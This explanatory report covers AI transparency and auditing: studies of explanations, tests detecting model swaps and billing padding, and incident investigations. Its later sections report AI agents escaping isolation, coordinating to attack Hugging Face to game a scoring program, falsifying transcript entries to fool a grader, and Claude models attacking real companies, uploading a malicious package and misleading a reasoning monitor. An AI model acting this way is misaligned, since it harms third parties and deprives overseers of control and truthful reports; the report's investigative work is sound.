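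On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who had learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who had learned how it reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

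The general explanation, which described how the AI system works, lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and the specific one, which explained the recommendation itself, lowered it by 0.93. The general explanation had most of the effect of the specific one, even though nobody could use it to judge whether the system had made a mistake in their case. The announcement describes groups that differed in the explanation they received, not in whether the court was right. If 100 people lose their cases and 10 of the rulings are wrong, a useful explanation would encourage the 10 people who were wrongly ruled against to appeal and discourage the other 90. An explanation that makes all 100 less likely to appeal saves the court time but leaves more mistakes uncorrected. A false explanation might discourage appeals just as well, which gives a dishonest provider another reason to write one.

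In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments that tested understanding directly. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its weights. When the model had few inputs, people who saw the weights were better at predicting its estimate for a new apartment. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

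Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, which credit scoring uses, but not with text. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones had helped them. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Trust and satisfaction are therefore poor substitutes for a test with known errors.

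Being able to predict a system is not enough to contest its decisions. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue that current explanations only describe how a system works, while the people it judges also need a justification. An applicant refused by a bank may understand that it counts her debt three times, but to object she needs the bank's reason for doing so, which she could then challenge as false or irrelevant to her.

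Laboratory studies can show that an explanation caused a change, because researchers choose at random who receives it. When they plant the errors, they also know which answers people should have questioned. But participants who imagine losing a court case have nothing at stake, and they can rate their intention to appeal on a seven-point scale without paying fees or meeting a deadline. Real applicants have more reason to read a letter carefully, and some have a lawyer or relative who can help.

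Real applicants know things about their own cases that no participant can know about an invented one. A refused applicant can spot a clerk's typing error in a plain list of her own data, without an attribution or counterfactual. Experiments with invented cases may therefore underestimate the value of the simplest disclosures. A lender could test this by sending different kinds of letter to randomly chosen applicants and counting the errors that each kind brought to light.

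## What outsiders can observe in systems now in service

Suppose a consumer organisation can send made-up applications to the bank. It submits the refused applicant's figures, an income of 2, a debt of 1 and 3 years at the address, and is refused. A month later it submits the same figures and is accepted. The rule must have changed, because a fixed formula gives the same answer to the same input. The bank may have lowered its threshold from 5 to 4, or it may now deduct 2 points per unit of debt instead of 3, which would raise the applicant's score to 5. The organisation could distinguish between these two changes by sending a few more applications, but it could not learn why the bank made the change, however many it sent.

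Asking a language model the same question twice and comparing the answers doesn't show whether the model has changed, because an unchanged model may answer differently each time. So researchers checking whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises compare many answers.

### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. An auditor sends each of 25 prompts about ten times to the service and about ten times to the copy. She measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where their tokens match. She then averages this count over pairs of answers from the service, pairs from the copy, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the service and the copy is the sum of the first two averages minus twice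 the mixed average. For example, if the three averages are 12, 10 and 8, the distance is 12 + 10 − 16 = 6. If the same model produced all the answers, the averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

Chance alone produces some distance, so the auditor can split all the answers at random into two groups and measure again, repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the distances between random groups, she concludes that the service and the copy differ. In trials with models that the researchers had altered themselves, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent. One alteration was quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits and makes it cheaper to run.

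In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one model. All of them offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run a trusted copy for comparison. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from the trusted copy's. The test was strict enough that chance should produce fewer than one false alarm among the 31. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

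Every Perplexity endpoint failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, though he did this work at Stanford and the team shared nothing with the providers before publication.

A mismatch between a service's outputs and those of a reference copy doesn't show that the provider swapped the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of two small models, with each model set to always choose the most likely next token. The outputs still never matched exactly, probably because the services used different hardware and software.

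### Resold models

The maker's own interface is the best available reference for a model with secret weights, so auditors have mostly used it to test resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 "shadow" services and 187 academic papers that had used them. These services sell unofficial access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the makers don't offer it. Of 24 endpoints the researchers tested at three popular services, 11 failed a check that compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's interface and about 37 percent through the resellers.

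Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy does not identify its cause, and that even a match with a different known model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it. They do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test.

Outsiders can now check cheaply whether a reseller of access to language models is supplying the model it claims to. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) request trivial choices, such as a random number, letter or colour. Language models choose some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. If the official interface returns the number 7 in 40 of 50 attempts and the reseller returns it in only 15, the difference is unlikely to have arisen by chance. With five such questions and 250 requests, which cost between a third of a cent and five cents, the test detected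 most substitutions of one model for another among 16 models.

However, some models failed the test after only a minor change of settings. Miao and colleagues say that the test alone can't distinguish a substitute model from an added search tool or another change in the surrounding software. A reseller that recognises the test's odd questions could also pass them to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one.

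### Substitutions that escape the tests

Quantised copies of a model are hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised copy, but accuracy stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98 percent of the time. Standard exams don't help much either. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a widely used test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8. Asking the model what it is also fails, because models can usually give their family name but not their size or precision, and a hidden instruction can make them give another name.

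Gao and colleagues' test performed worse when Cai and colleagues tried it than in the original trials. On smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20 percent of the time. On larger models, it worked until the provider mixed genuine and substitute answers. The distance it measures shrinks with the square of the share of substitutes, so replacing a fifth of the answers produces only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) of the distance that replacing them all would. At that share, the test detected the substitution about 5 percent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

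Accidental faults can be just as hard to detect. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to one of its models.

Token probabilities would give a much stronger signal, but an auditor needs the weights to compute the expected values. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that rerunning a request with the same random seed requires the weights, the complete hidden context and the seed, none of which the customer of a closed model has. Providers could instead supply cryptographic proofs that the advertised model ran, but proving one pass through a medium-sized model can take close to 15 minutes, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

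### Watching one service over time

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare its current behavior with its past behavior, without a trusted copy. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) justifies such monitoring with an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially within several months. But as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out, that finding came from comparing explicitly different versions. Unannounced changes under a single name are harder to detect.

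*Log Probability Tracking* looked for changes in deployed models by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and recording the probabilities of the first token of the reply. It found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. The study had no independent record of real changes to check against, so it used a high threshold that would have missed small ones.

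Only 23 percent of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own interface.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a test that needs only text to detect changes in a model. They look for "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. Suppose a model answers such a prompt with "A" half the time and "B" half the time. A tiny change to its weights can break the tie, so that the model always answers "A". An unchanged model asked three times a day would still give three identical answers on one day in four, so the researchers used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted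 only shifts that lasted at least four days.

Researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one, showing that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model twice the size. The other seven had no such confirmation, though two may have been part of a similar swap. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year. The method can't work where the provider hides the start of the output, as happened with two reasoning models on Amazon's service.

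Providers also supply their own identifiers. OpenAI sells dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and with each answer it has returned a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129, and the most common one accompanied a tenth of its answers.

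Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a dated name does not identify a fixed system. That is true of the whole configuration, but the answers may have changed much less than the codes did. *Log Probability Tracking* had detected no change in the same dated version between June and December 2025, though the comparison is loose because the two periods don't overlap. Many of the codes may reflect only different machines or serving software, so a new code is weak evidence that a model has begun to behave differently.

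### Paying for text that nobody can see

Customers pay for reasoning traces they are not allowed to read. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), invisible reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens". The paper shows a request that used 2,624 of them. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one. It cites a single benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

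A customer sees the total number of tokens on her bill but can't count the hidden ones herself. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should check both whether the total is plausible and whether the hidden text contributed to the answer, since a provider could pad it. Sun and colleagues propose a way to do this without revealing the hidden text. The provider converts the hidden tokens into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and makes a cryptographic commitment to these lists, so that any later change can be detected. An auditor then requests a random sample of the lists and checks whether it matches the commitment and is related to the answer.

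In tests with artificially padded traces, this audit detected up to 94.7 percent of the padding attempts, but only 40.1 percent when a tenth of the tokens were fake. It also requires the provider's help. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider can pass this audit and two others, because the provider supplies or influences the evidence used in them. These results all come from simulated cheating and are not evidence that any company overcharges for hidden tokens.

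Some evidence about visible text comes from real services. A provider that charges by the token earns more from long answers and could add a hidden instruction that makes the model wordy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, test for this by asking each question with and without a request for a longer answer. If the request lengthens a typical answer from 200 tokens to 900, the model was probably not already being made wordy. If the plain answer has 1,000 tokens and the request adds only 100, something may already have been lengthening the model's answers.

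Seven of the 15 services they tested showed this pattern, compared with fewer than 2 percent of honest services in trials on models they controlled. But their definition covers any undisclosed measure that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so the result can't show whether a provider lengthened answers to pad its bills or to make them more thorough.

### After an odd answer

A developer who gets an odd answer from a language model through its programming interface may want to trace the cause herself. The table shows what the studies above found she could obtain. The entry on token probabilities dates from March 2025 and may be out of date.

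| Item | What the customer gets | What she still can't tell | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Dated names for some OpenAI models | Which configuration answered: 37 to 163 codes per dated name | Ristea and Mavroudis |
| Configuration code | A code from OpenAI's older interface, now marked as deprecated and missing from the newer one | What exactly a new code means | Ristea and Mavroudis |
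| Notice of changes | A public changelog from Together AI | Whether other providers made similar changes without notice | Chauvin and colleagues |
| Token probabilities | Up to 20 per token from OpenAI and DeepSeek, none from Anthropic | Whether a small shift comes from the model or the hardware | Cai and colleagues |
| Reasoning | A summary from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | What the full trace contained | *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* |
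| Amount of reasoning | A token count on the bill | Whether the count is right | Sun and colleagues |
| Hidden instructions | Nothing through the interface | Whether the provider changed them before the odd answer | Song |

None of these items identifies the cause, but a version name and a configuration code could help her rule out some explanations if she saved them with the answer. The statistical tests need even more preparation. If she starts sampling only after the odd answer, she has no earlier sample to compare with and cannot detect a change that had already happened.

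An outsider can also ask the company. *Log Probability Tracking* describes written inquiries sent to four providers in June and July 2025, asking whether a detected change had occurred and what it was. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Two of the four companies replied, and neither explained anything. Four companies are too few to give a general rate, and the letters concerned statistical shifts rather than decisions that had harmed someone. But the researchers had hourly measurements showing which endpoint had shifted and when, much more than an ordinary customer could put in a complaint.

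## Case reports: finding the cause after something went wrong

The researchers who wrote to four providers could not make them answer. After a criminal trial, a fatal crash or a break-in, the people looking for the cause may have a court order, a forensic expert or an invitation to the provider's offices. Reports of such cases show which evidence revealed the cause and who held it. They do not reliably show how often such searches succeed, because many cases become widely known only after somebody has obtained the evidence.

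### Horizon's known errors

In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu-owned company. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Many of them suspected the software, but they could see only the figures on their own terminals.

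Fujitsu had much better evidence. Its engineers kept a "Known Error Log" of faults and workarounds. The company also stored a detailed record of each branch's transactions, though it charged the Post Office for retrieving more than an agreed amount. In 2010 Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a fault that had produced wrong figures at dozens of branches. They warned in their note of the meeting that news of the fault could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's data. That October a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of theft. She was pregnant when the judge later sent her to prison. Her defence had questioned Horizon's reliability without knowing about this fault.

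The error log came out when Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued the Post Office. The Post Office disputed the log's relevance and said the log belonged to Fujitsu. Once the claimants' expert had access to the log and Fujitsu's fault reports, he could connect particular faults to wrong balances. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon's faults had created false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

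The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The court needed to decide only that the prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data and that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Neither the court nor Parliament had to identify the fault behind any particular shortfall, and for many branches the cause of the missing money may never be known.

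The law of evidence had made the subpostmasters' position worse. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that the computer behind their evidence had worked properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. A subpostmaster who wanted to rebut the presumption then needed records that only her accuser or its supplier held. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases, but this did not change the rule.

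### The data from a crashed Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran past a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of video and other data from the moments before impact, and deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for this data, Tesla said it did not have it. According to an August 2025 Washington Post report, the lawyers then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer and found signs that it had reached Tesla's servers. Tesla then located its own copy and told the court that it had made a mistake and had not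 deliberately hidden the data. The snapshot allowed the victims' experts to reconstruct what the car's software had detected before the impact.

On 1 August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the recovered data influenced them. They were also assigning blame, so the one-third figure can't be read as a measurement of cause.

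The lawyers succeeded because a computer with traces of the data had survived outside Tesla's control. A user who gets a harmful answer from a language model has no such computer to examine, because the model runs on the provider's servers. Unless she saved the conversation, the provider may hold every copy of the evidence.

### Providers looking for their own faults

In August 2025 users complained that the answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic took weeks to find out why, even though it had the weights, the code and the logs. That September it published an account of three overlapping faults. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), sometimes made the system overlook the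 most probable next token.

The faults affected different models on different hardware at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's routine tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis by restricting engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't read the answers that had gone wrong. In this case the secrecy protected customers' privacy from the provider's own staff. A customer could let engineers read her conversation by submitting it as feedback, which is a much smaller loss of privacy than giving them access to everyone's.

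OpenAI found its problem faster but was less sure of the cause. It began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after completing its release in April 2025. In a second account, published on 2 May, it said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some of the company's testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests and trials with users had gone well and it had no specific test for flattery.

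Only OpenAI could have known about the new reward, so the public learned of this cause from its account and could not have found it through outside testing. The explanation could still be wrong, and only retraining the model without the new reward would test it directly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running in July 2026. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

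Hugging Face could see what the attackers did but could not identify them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, and that it contacted the FBI. OpenAI had the agents' logs but did not yet know to look at them. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* recounts that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, an internal alarm led OpenAI to examine its systems. It found on 20 July that its agents were involved and announced this the next day. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

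The company then asked the evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and the terms of the inquiry.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions about matters such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents hid their actions. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also excluded the agents' later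 break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the use of similar message boards during training since May.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others in the public version. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

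### How the investigators checked what they received

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, including some they already had. This set included every transcript that matched a simple search for the main message board. In all, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

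Because they had both collections, they could test one against the other. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their agents had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the share they could read was a little over 90 percent. An investigator with only the transcripts would have had to take OpenAI's word that it had supplied nearly all of the relevant ones.

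This check could not show whether the transcripts were accurate. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained false entries made by the agents. The false entries that the investigators noticed were all small, obvious tests, and the agents made them to fool the program that scored the exercise, not human readers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed subtler falsifications, and the search that found the 96 transcripts missed some others.

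Another weakness was that the investigators relied on AI agents to do much of the reading, because the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the attackers. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacker's plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive.

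The investigators had no evidence that Sol had deliberately misled them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A second model from another company could have provided a partial check by reading a sample of the same transcripts. Wijk and colleagues write that they could not have done the work in the time they had without any AI help.

### Why the agents attacked

The transcripts and messages suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained it. Early accounts, including The Decoder's July article, which cited the forensic analysis, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

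The investigators believe OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their flags and passed. A large part of the explanation is therefore some agents' false belief that the check was in place, which they had formed by reading the research paper about ExploitGym. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own records, because an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for the scoring rules would search many of the same places. Only OpenAI had the decisive evidence, which was what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another.

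The tasks are another part of the explanation. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of those targets. OpenAI's report supports the connection. According to Forlini, 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but nobody reported running the same agents on solvable tasks to see whether the cheating stopped.

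The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness, and many that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their task. Once they reached the board, they also received requests from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. That might explain why so many joined in, but examining it was outside the investigation's scope. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also omits the agents' exact prompt.

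The investigators established in detail what happened and explained it by what the agents were trying to achieve, but they could not determine what in the agents' training had made them willing to attack another company for a test score.

### How independent the inquiry was

Before the inquiry began, METR listed what it thought a full investigation of this kind would need. The table compares this list, as The Decoder summarises it, with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

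| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
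| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it also prevented the most useful experiments.

Critics object that a company under investigation chose the dates, supplied the data and could edit the result. An investigator who needs the company's permission to investigate again also has a reason to be gentle. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter accusing OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asking whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote in Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel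 companies to provide documents and testimony.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say these considerations affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their answers to the seven questions. They add that OpenAI was forthcoming, gave them more data whenever they pointed out a serious gap, and set a good precedent by sharing unredacted transcripts at all.

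The report gives some support to this reply. It contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, and it describes its own weaknesses in enough detail for critics to use them. There is little sign that the investigators gave a false answer to please their host. The limits on scope did more damage than any softening of the wording could have, because even frank answers to seven questions leave out the causes in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Lawmakers also depended on what OpenAI had allowed. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) records that METR's president was one of the witnesses on the incident at the Senate's 30 September hearing on attacks by AI agents.

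### A diagnosis that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's experience shows how much the missing experiments could matter. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Claude had regularly called its surroundings a simulation in its reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. That conclusion made the incidents look more like operational failures than bad conduct by the model.

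In September the company withdrew this diagnosis. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It changed its mind largely because of reruns in which researchers edited the evidence given to the model, the kind of test Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software is installed from, and 15 systems installed it. If the model did this because it mistakenly believed the internet wasn't real, better evidence that it was real should have stopped it. When the researchers made the evidence clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding events, were also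 much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had known that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its assumption that it had permission was probably a real cause of the attack. A third model had called off its attack after realising that the systems were real. It continued on most reruns, so its restraint in the original incident may have been due to chance.

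These results weaken confidence in the account of motive at OpenAI, though they don't refute it. Wijk and colleagues had far more evidence than one model's reasoning, since hundreds of agents exchanged messages about the scoring program and acted on them. But the investigators could not rerun the main model with a different belief. If they had told it that the scoring program would never check how it got its flag, they could have seen whether it still attacked Hugging Face.

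Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, even with access to its own models, training data and staff. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and that adding more training on good conduct reduced such reasoning. The company's tests also showed that a monitoring program that reads reasoning traces would have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor.

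Outside scrutiny helped Anthropic find a fourth incident before any outside investigator had reported. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set that staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained the incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents and is broader than the one at OpenAI. It runs for an initial eight weeks instead of a few days, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. That resolves two of the main complaints about the earlier inquiry, that it was too short and covered too narrow a range of dates, but Anthropic can still refuse access next time.

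Wider access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also says that much of this material could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to trust its judgment on points where other experts might have disagreed.

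## Court rulings and statutes on explanation and trade secrets

OpenAI could decide what METR's investigators saw because it had invited them. A court, however, can order a company to produce its records, and a company that objects must give reasons that the other side can challenge. Rulings therefore show which secrecy claims survive examination by someone who can compel disclosure. They are weaker evidence of how much harm disclosure would do, because a judge who accepts that a formula is a trade secret has rarely measured what a rival would gain from seeing it.

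### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secret excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which the judges found too little to explain her score. Their decision was final, but the company gave her no further explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought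 CK had already received enough information, so she took the city to court.

The Vienna court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her a bad risk for €10 a month. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a provider can always invent a rule that fits a refusal, but Dun & Bradstreet's account did not even fit this one, which gave CK a reason to doubt it.

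A court-appointed expert said the company would have to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the account. These scores would have helped most with verification, because a company can easily invent a formula for one customer but would have trouble making it fit a year of other people's scores.

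The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A company must explain its calculation even if it is complicated.

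A company does not satisfy this duty by sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. This spares CK from having to work through a formula, but it also helps a company that wants to keep its formula secret. For a rule with three terms, like the bank's, the formula is probably the clearest explanation, and the Court's wording does not rule out sending it.

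The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, meaning an explanation that tells the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. It may have seen this as a way to explain a decision without disclosing the formula, but if the rule is linear, a complete counterfactual reveals the weights.

The words "actually applied" rule out an invented explanation, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the two results. But it did not adopt the expert's list, and it treated the right to check one's own data as separate from the right to an explanation. CK therefore gained a right to a true explanation but not to the other customers' scores, which would have helped her test it.

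### When only the judge sees the secret

The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which inspects it privately and decides how much the customer may see. Lawyers call this in camera review. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

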